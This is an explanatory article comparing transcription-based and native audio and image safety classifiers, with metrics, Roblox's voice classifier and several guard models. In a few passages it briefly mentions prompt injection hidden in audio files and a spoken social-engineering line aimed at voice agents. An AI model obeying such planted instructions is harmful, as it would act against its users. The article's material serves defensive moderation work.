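# Transcribe-then-moderate pipelines versus native-modality safety classifiers

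## How a safety check on speech or images is built

Content moderation means checking what people post, say or generate against a set of rules, and acting on whatever breaks them. Software often does the first check, and researchers have built far more of this software for text than for speech. A *transcribe-then-moderate pipeline*, also called a cascade, converts the audio or image to text and runs a text safety classifier on the result. A *native-modality classifier* classifies the waveform or pixels directly, without converting them to text. A *combined design* runs both on the same item and merges their outputs.

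A voice clip and a meme can show how these safety checks work. In the clip, a player in an online game tells another, slowly and quietly, "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of toxic speech in 30 languages, uses this sentence in its annotation guidelines to explain a veiled threat. Taken literally, the sentence is almost sympathetic. The meme, which is invented, is a photograph of a high bridge at dusk with the words "This is where you belong" across it, sent to an unhappy teenager. The photograph and the words are each harmless alone, but together they urge suicide.

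### Converting to text first

The pipeline starts with a conversion step, which for the clip is automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into a transcript. ASR splits the recording into short frames, computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each, and finds the most likely sequence of words. The resulting transcript contains the eleven words but leaves out how slowly and quietly they were spoken. Linguists call such features paralinguistic cues, the things a voice conveys beyond its words, such as tone, emphasis, emotion and apparent age.

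The meme needs two conversions to text. Optical character recognition (OCR) finds the lettering and returns "This is where you belong". A captioning model, which describes pictures in words, might return "a bridge over a river in the evening". The pipeline can join the two strings, but whether the combined text conveys the meme's message depends on what the caption includes.

After that, both items are ordinary text. The simplest text classifier is a word list, which would match nothing in either item. A neural classifier splits the text into small units, computes a vector for the whole text, and converts that vector into scores. Developers use the term "guard model" for a model that only judges whether an input or output violates a safety policy.

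A safety check usually gives a separate score for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service, shows the scores for one frame of a war film: about 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and close to zero for hate and sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 1. The service flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. Operators can set their own threshold for each category. One might block anything above 0.9, send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human moderator, and let the rest through. That operator would let the voice clip through if its transcript scored 0.4 for threats, but a stricter one would not. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so rules that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating.

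### Classifying the sound or the pixels

A native classifier typically has two parts, an encoder and a classification head. The encoder is a large network, pretrained on a lot of audio or images, that turns the raw signal into vectors. The classification head is a much smaller network, trained on labelled examples to predict a safety label from those vectors.

Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, give a compact example, built at the voice AI company Emvo. Their software first computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the recording holds in each of 80 frequency bands, using windows of 25 milliseconds that start every 10 milliseconds. The encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, and turns 30 seconds of spectrogram into 1,500 vectors. The system then averages them:

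h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

e_t is the encoder's vector at step t, T is the number of steps, and h is the average of these vectors over the whole clip. A two-layer head converts h into a probability that the clip is malicious, and the system compares that probability with a threshold. Ranjan and colleagues trained only the head, which has about 0.13 million of the system's 88.6 million parameters. Averaging dilutes brief sounds, so the method is better suited to detecting a sustained tone than a single shout.

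Whisper's decoder can write a transcript alongside the verdict, but the verdict does not depend on it. A system that produces text is still native if its verdict is not based on that text. In *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language*, Abu Nada, Latif and Qadir (2023) also describe a native system. They trained one encoder both to transcribe speech and to detect toxicity, because learning to transcribe improved the features, and then used only the toxicity output.

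The encoder receives the voice clip's slow, quiet delivery along with its words. Whether the classifier head uses the delivery depends on the examples it was trained on.

Image encoders do the same job on pixels, commonly by cutting the picture into patches and computing a vector for each. The lettering on the meme is also pixels, so the model must have learned to recognise words as well as a bridge. Some products mix the two approaches. OpenAI's moderation model accepts images directly but does not accept audio. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, of which six cover images. These are self-harm and violence, with their subcategories, and sexual content, without its subcategory for content involving minors. The other seven, including hate, harassment and illicit advice, cover only text, and a picture submitted without text scores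 zero for them. A developer who wants to catch a hateful slogan inside an image has to extract the words first and submit them as text, so the model is a native classifier for some harms and one stage of a pipeline for others.

An operator can also build a safety check without a classifier head, by prompting a general model. Audio-language models accept audio and answer in text, and vision-language models do the same with images. The operator attaches the clip or meme to a written instruction that asks for a judgement. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guards that accept text, images, audio and video, tells the model that it is an expert in content safety and asks for a verdict of safe or unsafe plus a risk category. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) imposes a fixed answer format so that a program can parse the reply.

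When a safety check works by prompting an audio-language model, the operator chooses the design by choosing what to attach to the prompt. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark of audio-language models as judges of spoken dialogue, has prompts for the audio alone, the transcript alone and both together, so one model can be used in any of the three ways.

Large general models do this well without special training. Of the fifteen models that Wang and colleagues tested, two of the best three were general-purpose. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 91.9 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.6, on a scale that combines how well a model detects harm with how well it avoids flagging harmless material. The best published dedicated guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. Size matters a good deal, though, as a general model with 3 billion parameters scored only 32.3.

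### Running both paths

*AudioGuard* presents a system of the same name that combines two paths. One feeds the waveform to an encoder built to tell speakers apart, with a head that scores cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. The other transcribes the clip with Whisper and passes the transcript to a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, which scores it for categories such as fraud, harassment and sexual content. The paths can run at the same time.

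Rules then combine the two sets of scores. Each rule has one or more threshold tests and an action (allow, block or send for review) that applies if all the tests pass. For example, a rule might block content if the child-voice score is at least τ₁ and the sexual-content score is at least τ₂, where the operator picks both thresholds. If rules conflict, a priority order decides which one applies. In Kang and colleagues' design, editing the rules changes the policy without retraining either path.

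For the voice clip, an operator could write a rule that fires when the transcript scores at least 0.3 for threats and the voice scores at least 0.7 for menace, provided someone has trained a menace detector. For the meme, the text path would extract the words and the native path would classify the picture.

The system can also merge the two paths more crudely, by flagging an item whenever either path does or by averaging their scores. It may also give the recording and the transcript together to one model, so that the weighing happens inside the model.

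### Between users, and around a model

Platforms face this choice when they moderate the voice chat, livestreams, uploaded clips and image posts that users share with one another. For example, the game platform Roblox runs a native classifier on its voice chat. The content could harm another person, and each platform sets its own rules. Kang and colleagues built their list of audio risks from the public policies of more than twenty services, including Discord, Twitch and Zoom.

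OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes safety checks on the input and output of a model that converses by voice. GPT-4o processes sound directly, but the checks mostly relied on transcripts. OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's reply, ran its existing text moderation model over the transcripts, and blocked the reply if that model found certain severe kinds of content. A separate classifier checked the output audio for changes from the approved preset voice to another, which a transcript can't show. The output side therefore combined transcript and audio checks under a simple rule that either one could block a reply.

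What counts as harmful differs between these settings. "I'm the system administrator; please reset the password" is unremarkable between two players, but Ranjan and colleagues label it malicious because their classifier protects voice agents that might obey it. The line about the family is a threat when one player says it to another, but may be harmless when a novelist asks a voice assistant to translate it. In a model's outputs, even a refusal to explain a weapon mentions the weapon, and OpenAI cautions that such refusals can trigger a flag.

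### Counting the mistakes

Evaluations of all these systems rest on the same few counts. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 clips, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 0.64. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the system flags, here 45 of 900, or 0.05. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Plain accuracy would be 93.5 percent, which is misleadingly high because a system that flagged nothing would reach 90 percent.

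Any of these can mislead on its own. The 3-billion-parameter model caught 96 and 99 percent of the harmful items in two of the audio sets that Wang and colleagues used, but it also flagged nearly all of the items when they replaced the recordings with silence.

Precision also depends on how common harmful content is. If only 10 of the 1,000 clips were harmful and the system kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 8 harmful clips and about 50 harmless ones, and precision would fall from 0.64 to roughly 0.14. Benchmarks tend to contain a high share of harmful content (78 percent of the items in *Omni-UBench* are unsafe), so their precision and F1 figures are a poor guide to performance on a service where nearly everything is harmless.

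Raising the threshold reduces false flags but lets more malicious clips through. Ranjan and colleagues report that, on their test set of 947 clips, the check missed 1.55 percent of malicious clips and wrongly flagged 0.45 percent of safe ones at a threshold of 0.10. At 0.70, it flagged no safe clips but missed 5.56 percent of malicious ones. Voice actors recorded the clips in English in a studio, so these figures illustrate the tradeoff but don't predict error rates on a noisy phone line.

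Pipelines also need a measure for the conversion step. *Word error rate* is the number of words wrongly substituted, dropped or inserted in a transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a recogniser transcribed the voice clip as "it would be the same if something happened to your family", it would have substituted two words out of eleven, a rate of 18 percent. The measure counts all words equally, so two other errors in the same sentence could give the same rate but leave the threat intact.

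### The comparison of 2021

Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) published an early comparison of the two designs using *DeToxy*, a collection of English speech that annotators had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Their experiments used about 20,000 utterances, a quarter of them toxic. The two-step system transcribed each utterance with wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pretrained on unlabelled audio, and then classified the transcript with BERT, a text model. The end-to-end system added a toxicity classifier directly to a wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

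Ghosh and colleagues scored the two-step and end-to-end systems by macro-F1, which computes F1 separately for toxic and non-toxic utterances and averages the two. The best two-step system using machine transcripts reached 0.744, and the best end-to-end system reached 0.877. But BERT scored 0.934 on transcripts made by people, the highest score in the study. The speech recognisers had average word error rates between 27 and 43 percent, so on this data transcription errors hurt the pipeline far more than the loss of information that words don't convey, such as tone. More than half of the utterances came from Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, with little menace in their tone.

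The end-to-end result also depended on retraining the encoder on toxic speech. With the encoder frozen and only the head trained, macro-F1 dropped to 0.457, barely above the roughly 0.43 from labeling everything harmless.

Later results were mixed. The MuTox classifier accepts vectors from either a speech encoder or a text encoder, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. *Seamless* (2023), the report on Meta's speech translation models in which the classifier first appeared, gives results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Averaged across languages, classifying speech directly scored 0.79 and using transcripts scored 0.78. For English, transcripts did much better, scoring 0.76 against 0.64. The transcripts now came from a version of Whisper, and only a small head was trained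 on top of the speech encoder, so neither of the conditions that had favoured the end-to-end system in 2021 still held. Costa-jussà and colleagues tested more languages and found that the transcript version scored higher on average after training on all of them. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) then took up the narrower problem of separating what speech contributes during training from what it contributes when the classifier is in use.

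The ranking of the designs therefore depends on the recogniser, the encoder and the kind of speech, so no single score can settle it. It is unclear how much of the harm in real speech lies outside the words, and which speakers are most affected by the recogniser's mistakes. Images have no transcript in the way speech does, and it is also unclear how far lessons from audio apply to memes. People trying to evade a check will look for its weakest part, which may be the conversion, the encoder or the rule that combines their outputs. Live conversation leaves little time for these steps, and every extra model costs money. Someone whose account is suspended over four seconds of speech may also want to know how the system interpreted it.

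## The case for converting to text first

People who favour the pipeline argue that most violations are in the words themselves. A slur, a stranger's home address or a request for bomb-making instructions would break the rules just the same if someone had typed it. Even Kang and colleagues, who built a combined system because they think transcripts miss too much, write that in voice chat "the dominant risks are transcript-level policy violations". This is a plausible judgement about ordinary traffic, but they give no count to support it.

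If they are right, moderating speech is mostly moderating text, which developers have done for years. The other arguments are practical. Text classifiers have far more training data and cover more languages. A company can apply one written policy to whatever its users type, upload or say, and its engineers can replace the recogniser or the classifier without changing the other.

Some evidence from outside safety suggests that words are often enough. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares audio-language models with pipelines, partly on three tasks that a person could do from a transcript, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging whether a film review is favourable. Two pipelines whose speech recognisers differed a lot in quality gave nearly the same answers, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Among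 the audio-language models, only Google's Gemini matched or beat the pipeline on all three tasks. But transcription errors matter less in sorting news than in moderation, because a football story has dozens of words that indicate its topic, while a threat may depend on a single word.

### Data and languages

*One Mean Log-Mel Vector per Phoneme* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, puts the text available for training language models at more than 10¹³ words. That is at least a thousand times as much as the largest collection of roughly transcribed speech, which has 680,000 hours but fewer than 10¹⁰ words. These are raw words without safety labels, but Kang and colleagues describe the nine safety datasets they list, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails, as predominantly text-only too. They argue that training a single audio model to judge everything would require recordings that annotators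 had labelled for both sounds and meaning, which is expensive at scale.

A pipeline avoids the shortage because it doesn't need recordings with safety labels. The recogniser learns from transcribed recordings and the classifier from sentences labelled for safety, and both kinds of data are plentiful. One public speech dataset, Nvidia's Granary v2, covers 463,062 hours in 48 languages (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model*).

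Developers can also reuse text test sets. To evaluate GPT-4o, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to synthetic speech, then scored transcripts of the model's spoken replies with its usual text classifier. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic voices might not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use.

A result from Kang and colleagues supports the language argument. They fine-tuned their text classifier on English labels only and tested it in 17 languages. F1 rose in all of them, from 0.657 to 0.862 in English, from 0.523 to 0.689 in Spanish and from 0.415 to 0.562 in Hindi. An operator can therefore get some protection in Hindi without labelling any Hindi, although 0.562 is still a weak score. The non-English test items were machine-translated, so they probably contain little of the slang and mixed-language speech of real users.

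Conversion can help even with dialects that the text classifier has never seen. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) examines how well models identify the intent or topic of German dialect speech. Recognisers, especially Whisper, tend to transcribe dialect into something close to standard German, and the closer a Swiss German transcript was to the standard, the better the text models classified it. Text models did best on standard German, but models that worked directly on the speech still tended to do better on dialect, so conversion only narrows the gap there.

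### Applying text rules to recordings

Stream sells moderation to developers of chat apps and social feeds. According to its documentation, *Audio Moderation*, the engine accepts a voice message at once and marks the check as pending. It then downloads the file, identifies the language, transcribes the speech and classifies the transcript. The developer chooses the classifier, either a conventional language-processing engine that supports certain languages or a large language model with no fixed list of languages. If the transcript matches one of the developer's rules, such as one that flags hatred, the engine applies the action. Flagged items go to a queue where a moderator can play the recording and read the transcript.

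The whole process takes a few seconds to a few minutes and doesn't delay the upload. Stream officially supports transcription in 57 languages and advises customers who rely on any other language to test a sample first. The engine skips moderation for files larger than 25 megabytes and for most unsupported formats.

Text and audio can share a classifier but have different policies. Stream's text rules don't apply to recordings until the developer adds them to a separate audio configuration, and audio moderation stays off until that configuration has at least one rule with an action. The developer can copy the text rules or write stricter ones for voice. If the developer transcribes the audio elsewhere and submits the transcript, however, Stream applies the text rules.

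For Zscaler, a network security company, the main selling point is that a single policy covers both text and audio. Its AI Guard product inspects what employees send to AI tools, and since December 2026 that has included audio. *Zscaler adds Nvidia speech recognition to AI Guard* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the product transcribes an uploaded meeting or customer call with Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 ASR, then applies the customer's existing security and data protection policies before the AI tool receives the file. It looks for confidential material, such as unreleased financial results, and for prompt injection, which is instructions planted in a file to hijack the AI that processes it. *Zscaler extends AI Guard to inspect audio before tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that Zscaler runs the recogniser on its own infrastructure, so no outside transcription company handles the recordings.

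This use suits the pipeline about as well as any use could, because a profit forecast is equally confidential whether someone whispers or shouts it. Zscaler, the vendor, says the addition closes part of a security gap around audio, but neither article gives a detection rate.

Customers of both companies can also benefit when speech recognition improves, which takes no work by safety teams. In October 2026 Nvidia released another model in the same family, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which handles 40 languages and accepts a list of jargon in advance. Dotson cites Nvidia's error rates of 30.8 percent out of the box, 20.8 percent with careful prompting, and 11.8 percent on Indian medical speech after fine-tuning. A game company could presumably supply a list of its players' slang without changing its text classifier.

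### Checking a voice assistant

GPT-4o is an early example of the same reasoning at an AI laboratory. In 2024, OpenAI moderated its voice conversations by running an existing moderation model on transcripts of both sides. The example also bears on the single-policy argument, because OpenAI enforced a different policy for voice without a different classifier. It thought that erotic or violent material could be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written, so it restricted such speech by running the existing text model on a transcript of the user's request.

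By then OpenAI had stopped using a pipeline for the conversation itself. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, which lost information between models and made replies slow and stilted. Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model, GPT-4o. Its successor GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can also listen and speak at the same time.

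OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) does not specify whether the system's safety checks use transcripts, sound or both. It describes protections meant to be on par with those for text models, plus some new ones for voice. These check what the user and the model say as the conversation unfolds, and can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide to building spoken assistants, recommends a chained pipeline to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, run policy checks before the assistant answers, or replace one component without changing the others. Developers who choose a native voice model can still run text checks. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT‑Live‑1 supplies a transcript of the user's speech and the text of its own replies,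 and a developer can pass both to a text classifier.

Transcript checks work better on the assistant's side of the conversation than on the user's. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the manual for its agent software, describes checks that run on the transcript of a reply after every 100 characters and again at the end. Speaking a sentence usually takes longer than generating its text, so the software can often cut off a bad reply before the user hears it. The transcript of the user's words may arrive after the model has begun to answer. OpenAI also advises developers to treat that transcript as a rough guide, because the model interprets the audio directly and may have understood something else.

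Developers can solve the timing problem by making the model wait for the safety check. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and AI models, does this automatically. Its *Realtime API Guardrails* explains that the gateway turns off automatic replies when a session begins, then transcribes each turn and checks the text before asking the model to respond. If the text fails the check, the user hears a spoken warning. Waiting does not fix the mismatch between the transcript and the model's own interpretation.

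### Preparing a classifier for bad transcripts

A text classifier trained only on clean writing can misclassify transcripts, which often lack punctuation and contain misheard words. To prepare it for these errors, developers have a speech synthesiser read labelled sentences aloud, run a recogniser over the recordings and train the classifier on the resulting transcripts, keeping the original labels. A threat about someone's family might come back with "a shame" misheard as "the same", still labelled as a threat, so the classifier learns to recognise the threat without the word "shame". But if the recogniser loses the only harmful word in a sentence, the classifier learns to flag a harmless one.

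The method is older than audio guard models. *Telephonetic* (2019) uses Tacotron 2 to turn text into a spectrogram, WaveGlow to turn the spectrogram into sound, and the DeepSpeech recogniser to turn the sound back into text. Each additional voice required its own trained pair of synthesis models. *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (2023) instead uses the same loop to test how well a finished text model tolerates recognition errors.

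Kang and colleagues found that the round trip raised a safety classifier's accuracy on content from 91.7 to 94.8 percent, averaged over two sets of spoken test items, cutting its errors by more than a third. However, they made much of the test speech with synthesisers and voice cloning, so the errors in training probably resembled those in the test. *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding* (2024) notes that recognisers make different errors on human recordings than on synthetic speech, so the gain on real voice chat could well be smaller.

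Another approach learns the errors from human recordings. *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors* (2021) starts with speech that people have already transcribed, runs a recogniser over it and keeps the sentences where the two versions differ. Each training example joins the correct sentence to the misheard one, with a separator between them. A small GPT model then learns to maximise

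Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th word or word fragment of the joined text and p is the probability that the model gives it after seeing everything before it. Once trained, the model can take any clean sentence and continue with a plausible misheard version, so developers no longer need a synthesiser.

A cruder alternative replaces single words. For a word x, the developer picks the substitute w with the highest score S(w | x), an estimate of how likely the recogniser is to write w when someone says x. The scores come from a table of past recognition errors or from how similar the words sound.

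Training the classifier on one recogniser's errors can undermine the claimed advantage that engineers can replace either part alone. A classifier that has adapted to Whisper's mistakes may do worse with Nemotron's. *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding* addresses this problem by proposing a way to generate errors that carry over between recognisers. An operator who changes the recogniser should at least test the classifier again, and may have to retrain it.

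### What the position gives up

Stream acknowledges the main limitation in its documentation: "Only spoken content is analyzed." Its engine can judge music and background noise only if the speech recogniser finds words in them, so a recording of gunfire or sexual moaning would normally pass. A transcript also can't show that the speaker is a child, or that a voice is imitating a politician's.

Transcription also removes tone. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether voice systems change their decisions when the speaker's voice gives them reason to. The decisions of a pipeline combining Whisper with the text model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 0.01 between the recording and the transcript, which is indistinguishable from zero. Keeping fillers and repetitions in the transcript made no difference. Adding written tags for emotions and background sounds raised the shift to 0.06, but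 the margin of error included zero, so annotating the transcript recovers a little at best.

Supporters of the pipeline accept these losses partly because they barely affect some uses, such as Zscaler's search for confidential information. Where sound matters, an operator can add a narrow detector and keep the text check for everything else. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, adding a classifier for unauthorised voices and filters for music.

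Supporters of converting to text first can also point out that a model with access to the sound may not use it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, the audio-language model Ultravox behaved almost like a pipeline. Microsoft's Phi-4-MM got only 30.2 percent right on a test of emotion in dialogue and seemed to discard the acoustic information it needed. An operator who switched to such a model would lose the advantages of text and learn little more about the speaker's tone. However, this argument depends on the model, and newer results support it less. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, eleven audio-native systems responded to vocal cues more than the words-only pipeline did.

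## The case for classifying the sound or image directly

Supporters of native classifiers argue that converting to text discards evidence, such as tone, background sound or the content of a picture, that no text classifier can recover. The recogniser can also introduce errors. If it transcribes a threat as a harmless sentence, the threat will pass however accurate the text classifier is.

In *The Power of Voice-Native AI*, Mike T. (2025) makes this case for Modulate, a Boston company that sells voice moderation. He argues that tone, intent and context often separate a harmless joke from real harm, so tools that rely on transcripts flag innocent remarks and miss subtle abuse. But he offers no measurements, and he compares Modulate's product with systems that search transcripts for keywords, which are weaker than a pipeline that gives the transcript to a language model.

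Modulate became known for ToxMod, which has helped moderate voice chat in the game Call of Duty since 2023. Its main product is now Velma, which looks for emotion, emphasis, intent and signs of a synthetic voice, then combines these signals to identify events such as harassment or attempted fraud while the call is still going on. Velma selects from more than 100 small audio models for each task. Modulate raised $25 million in September 2026, bringing its total funding to $60 million, and plans to expand into fraud prevention, customer service and the supervision of AI voice agents (Dina, 2026, *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls*).

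Modulate claims that Velma is twice as accurate as general-purpose language models at finding real problems, raises seven times fewer false alarms, and is up to 1,000 times more efficient than a single large model. These are the vendor's own comparisons. Even if they are right, they don't show how Velma would compare with a good speech recogniser followed by a text classifier built for moderation.

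### How Roblox trained its voice classifier

Roblox classifies voice chat directly because transcribing all of it would have been too slow and needed too much computing power, according to its *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024). Its engineers also built a transcription pipeline, but used it only to produce training data.

Roblox started with almost no labelled recordings, and collecting thousands of hours for each language would have taken years. So its pipeline split voice chat at the silences, transcribed each piece with an openly available speech recogniser and ran the company's text filter on the transcript. The filter combines a language model, DistilBERT, with hand-written patterns. The engineers then trained a classifier to predict the filter's labels from the sound alone. Moderators labelled a smaller set of recordings by hand for testing.

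The first classifier used WavLM base+, a speech encoder that Microsoft pretrained on unlabelled audio. The engineers added a classification head and retrained the whole network on 2,300 hours of machine-labelled chat. The results were encouraging, but the model took 102 milliseconds to process each second of sound, which was too slow for live use on the platform. They cut this to 50 milliseconds through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher was a Whisper encoder, and the student was a cut-down WavLM with 48 million parameters, half as many as the first model had. Roblox (2025) built its next classifier, which covers eight languages, from the same elements.

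The classifier takes up to 15 seconds of speech at a time, because three-quarters of the utterances in Roblox's voice chat are shorter than that. It gives a separate probability for each category of violation, since one remark can be both profane and bullying. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

L = −Σ [y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c)]

where the sum runs over the categories, p_c is the predicted probability of category c, and y_c is 1 if the clip's label includes that category and 0 if it doesn't. In 2024 the categories were profanity, bullying, discrimination, dating and "other", which held rare violations such as references to drugs or self-harm, plus one for no violation.

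In the 2024 system, a smaller model first checks whether the audio contains speech, which removes about 10 percent of the traffic before the classifier runs. The system would therefore normally have skipped a recording of gunfire, as a transcription pipeline would. A native classifier can still depend on an earlier component that may fail.

When the classifier finds a violation, a second model selects the consequence, starting with a warning. Roblox reports that severe abuse reports fell by 15.3 percent and violations per minute of speech by 11.4 percent after the first rollout. This is evidence that detection followed by warnings changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that direct classification was responsible, since warnings based on transcripts might have had the same effect. Roblox says the compact model is as accurate as its labelling pipeline but gives no figures to support this.

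### Teaching a speech model with text

*Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to improve such a classifier by using transcripts during training but only audio afterwards. The researchers, who all worked at Roblox, used the encoder from the small version of Whisper in this paper instead of WavLM.

Each training clip came with its machine transcript. A second network, Multilingual E5 Large, turned the transcript into a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers kept this text encoder fixed and trained the speech encoder to produce a matching vector from the sound. A small additional layer adjusted the speech vectors to the right length, and the software averaged them over the clip. The full training objective was

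L = α L_classifier + (1 − α) L_text

L_classifier is the cross-entropy on the harm labels, L_text measures how badly the speech and text vectors match, and α sets the balance between them. The version of L_text that worked best was a contrastive loss, which for clip i is

−log [exp(sim(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ)]

Here xᵢ is the vector for the speech and yᵢ is the vector for its transcript. The sum covers the transcripts of all clips in the same training batch. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and τ is a constant that the researchers set to 1. The loss is low when a clip's vector is closer to the vector for its own transcript than to those for the other transcripts. After training, the classifier runs without the transcripts or the text encoder.

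Liu and colleagues tested the method on 493 hours of real English voice chat with human labels. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The baseline was the same classifier without the text loss.

| Category | Baseline | With text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 35.4 | 37.9 |
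| Mean | 58.2 | 62.8 |

The relative improvement was about 11 percent across five languages and reached 23 percent for bullying in German. In English, the best result came from setting α to 0.1, which put 90 percent of the weight on matching the transcript and 10 percent on predicting harm.

These results suggest that a native classifier may still learn mainly from words. Suppose a menacing recording and a sympathetic one both say "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". If the recogniser transcribed both correctly, they would get the same text vector and the same machine label, which reflects what a text filter would decide. Neither part of the training would then train the model to distinguish them, even though the encoder receives the tone.

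The category scores fit this reading, since profanity depends on a few words while bullying often depends on delivery. They don't prove it, because bullying takes many more verbal forms than profanity and would also be harder for a text classifier to detect.

Training on machine labels also brings back some of the recogniser's mistakes. A large dataset can average out random errors, but if the recogniser always mishears a particular slang term, the labels will be wrong in the same way every time, and the native model will probably learn the mistake.

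Moderators who listen to a recording can respond to its tone, so their labels can capture what a text filter misses. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the third version was trained on 250,000 hours with machine labels and 29,000 hours with human labels. About a tenth of the training data could therefore teach the model something it couldn't learn from the text filter. Roblox doesn't mention text alignment in the model cards for its second and third versions, so the released classifiers may not use it.

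### How much Roblox's classifier catches

Roblox reported an average precision of 94.48 percent for the first open version of its classifier, counting any type of violation as a positive. In 2024, the company warned that a score like this comes from recordings with many violations, such as those in abuse reports, and won't carry over to ordinary chat.

The second version's model card gives results on recordings that resemble normal traffic. A clip is flagged if any of its six category scores exceeds a threshold, which Roblox set for each language so that the system flags 1 percent of harmless clips. In English, precision was 63.9 percent and recall 58.2 percent. Roblox says this recall is 92 percent higher than the first version's at the same false positive rate. That would mean the first version caught about 30 percent of violations under these conditions, despite its average precision above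 94 percent.

The English figures also reveal how common violations were in the test set. If π is the share of harmful clips, r is recall, f is the false positive rate and P is precision, then

P = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Solving for π gives

π = fP / (fP + r(1 − P)) = 0.00639 / (0.00639 + 0.2101) ≈ 0.03

About 3 percent of the clips were harmful, or 295 in every 10,000. The classifier would catch 172 of those, miss 123 and flag 97 harmless clips. An operator could use it to send warnings or choose clips for human review, but automatic bans based on its flags would punish many innocent players.

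The same calculation for the other languages changes how the results look:

| Language | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Implied share of harmful clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.9 | 58.2 | 3.0 |
| Spanish | 76.1 | 63.2 | 4.8 |
| German | 69.9 | 74.1 | 3.0 |
| French | 70.3 | 69.8 | 3.3 |
| Portuguese | 85.4 | 58.0 | 9.2 |
| Italian | 86.6 | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Korean | 78.0 | 64.6 | 5.2 |
| Japanese | 56.7 | 57.7 | 2.2 |

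Italian has the highest precision only because its test set contained so many harmful clips. If the share of harmful clips were the same as in the English set, Italian's precision would be about 61 percent, slightly below English. German has the best recall, and its share of harmful clips is similar to that of English, so its lead is more meaningful than Italian's.

The third version covers 30 languages. Roblox reports English recall of 67.9 percent and precision of 68.5 percent, again with 1 percent false positives. Recall in the other languages ranges from 29.5 percent in Czech to 75.2 percent in Polish, so the model protects players in some countries far less than in others. Published recall is lower than before in the seven other languages that the second version covered, although the test recordings may have changed. Roblox reports an overall gain of 14 percent for the eight older languages,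 weighted by their use in voice chat.

This version also has an output for disruptive audio, which a transcript could hardly represent. Roblox left that category out of the evaluation, although a native classifier should have its clearest advantage there. The evaluation also has no result from a transcription pipeline on the same recordings. The published figures show that direct classification works at the scale of a large game platform, with 10,000 requests per second at peak, but they can't show that it catches more than transcription would.

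### Guard models for text, images, video and sound

Some researchers want one native model to check text, images, video and audio. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents two such models, also called OmniGuard, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers built both from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba that already accepts all four forms. An operator supplies a safety policy and an item in one or more of these forms. The model labels the item safe or unsafe, lists any categories it violates and gives a short written explanation.

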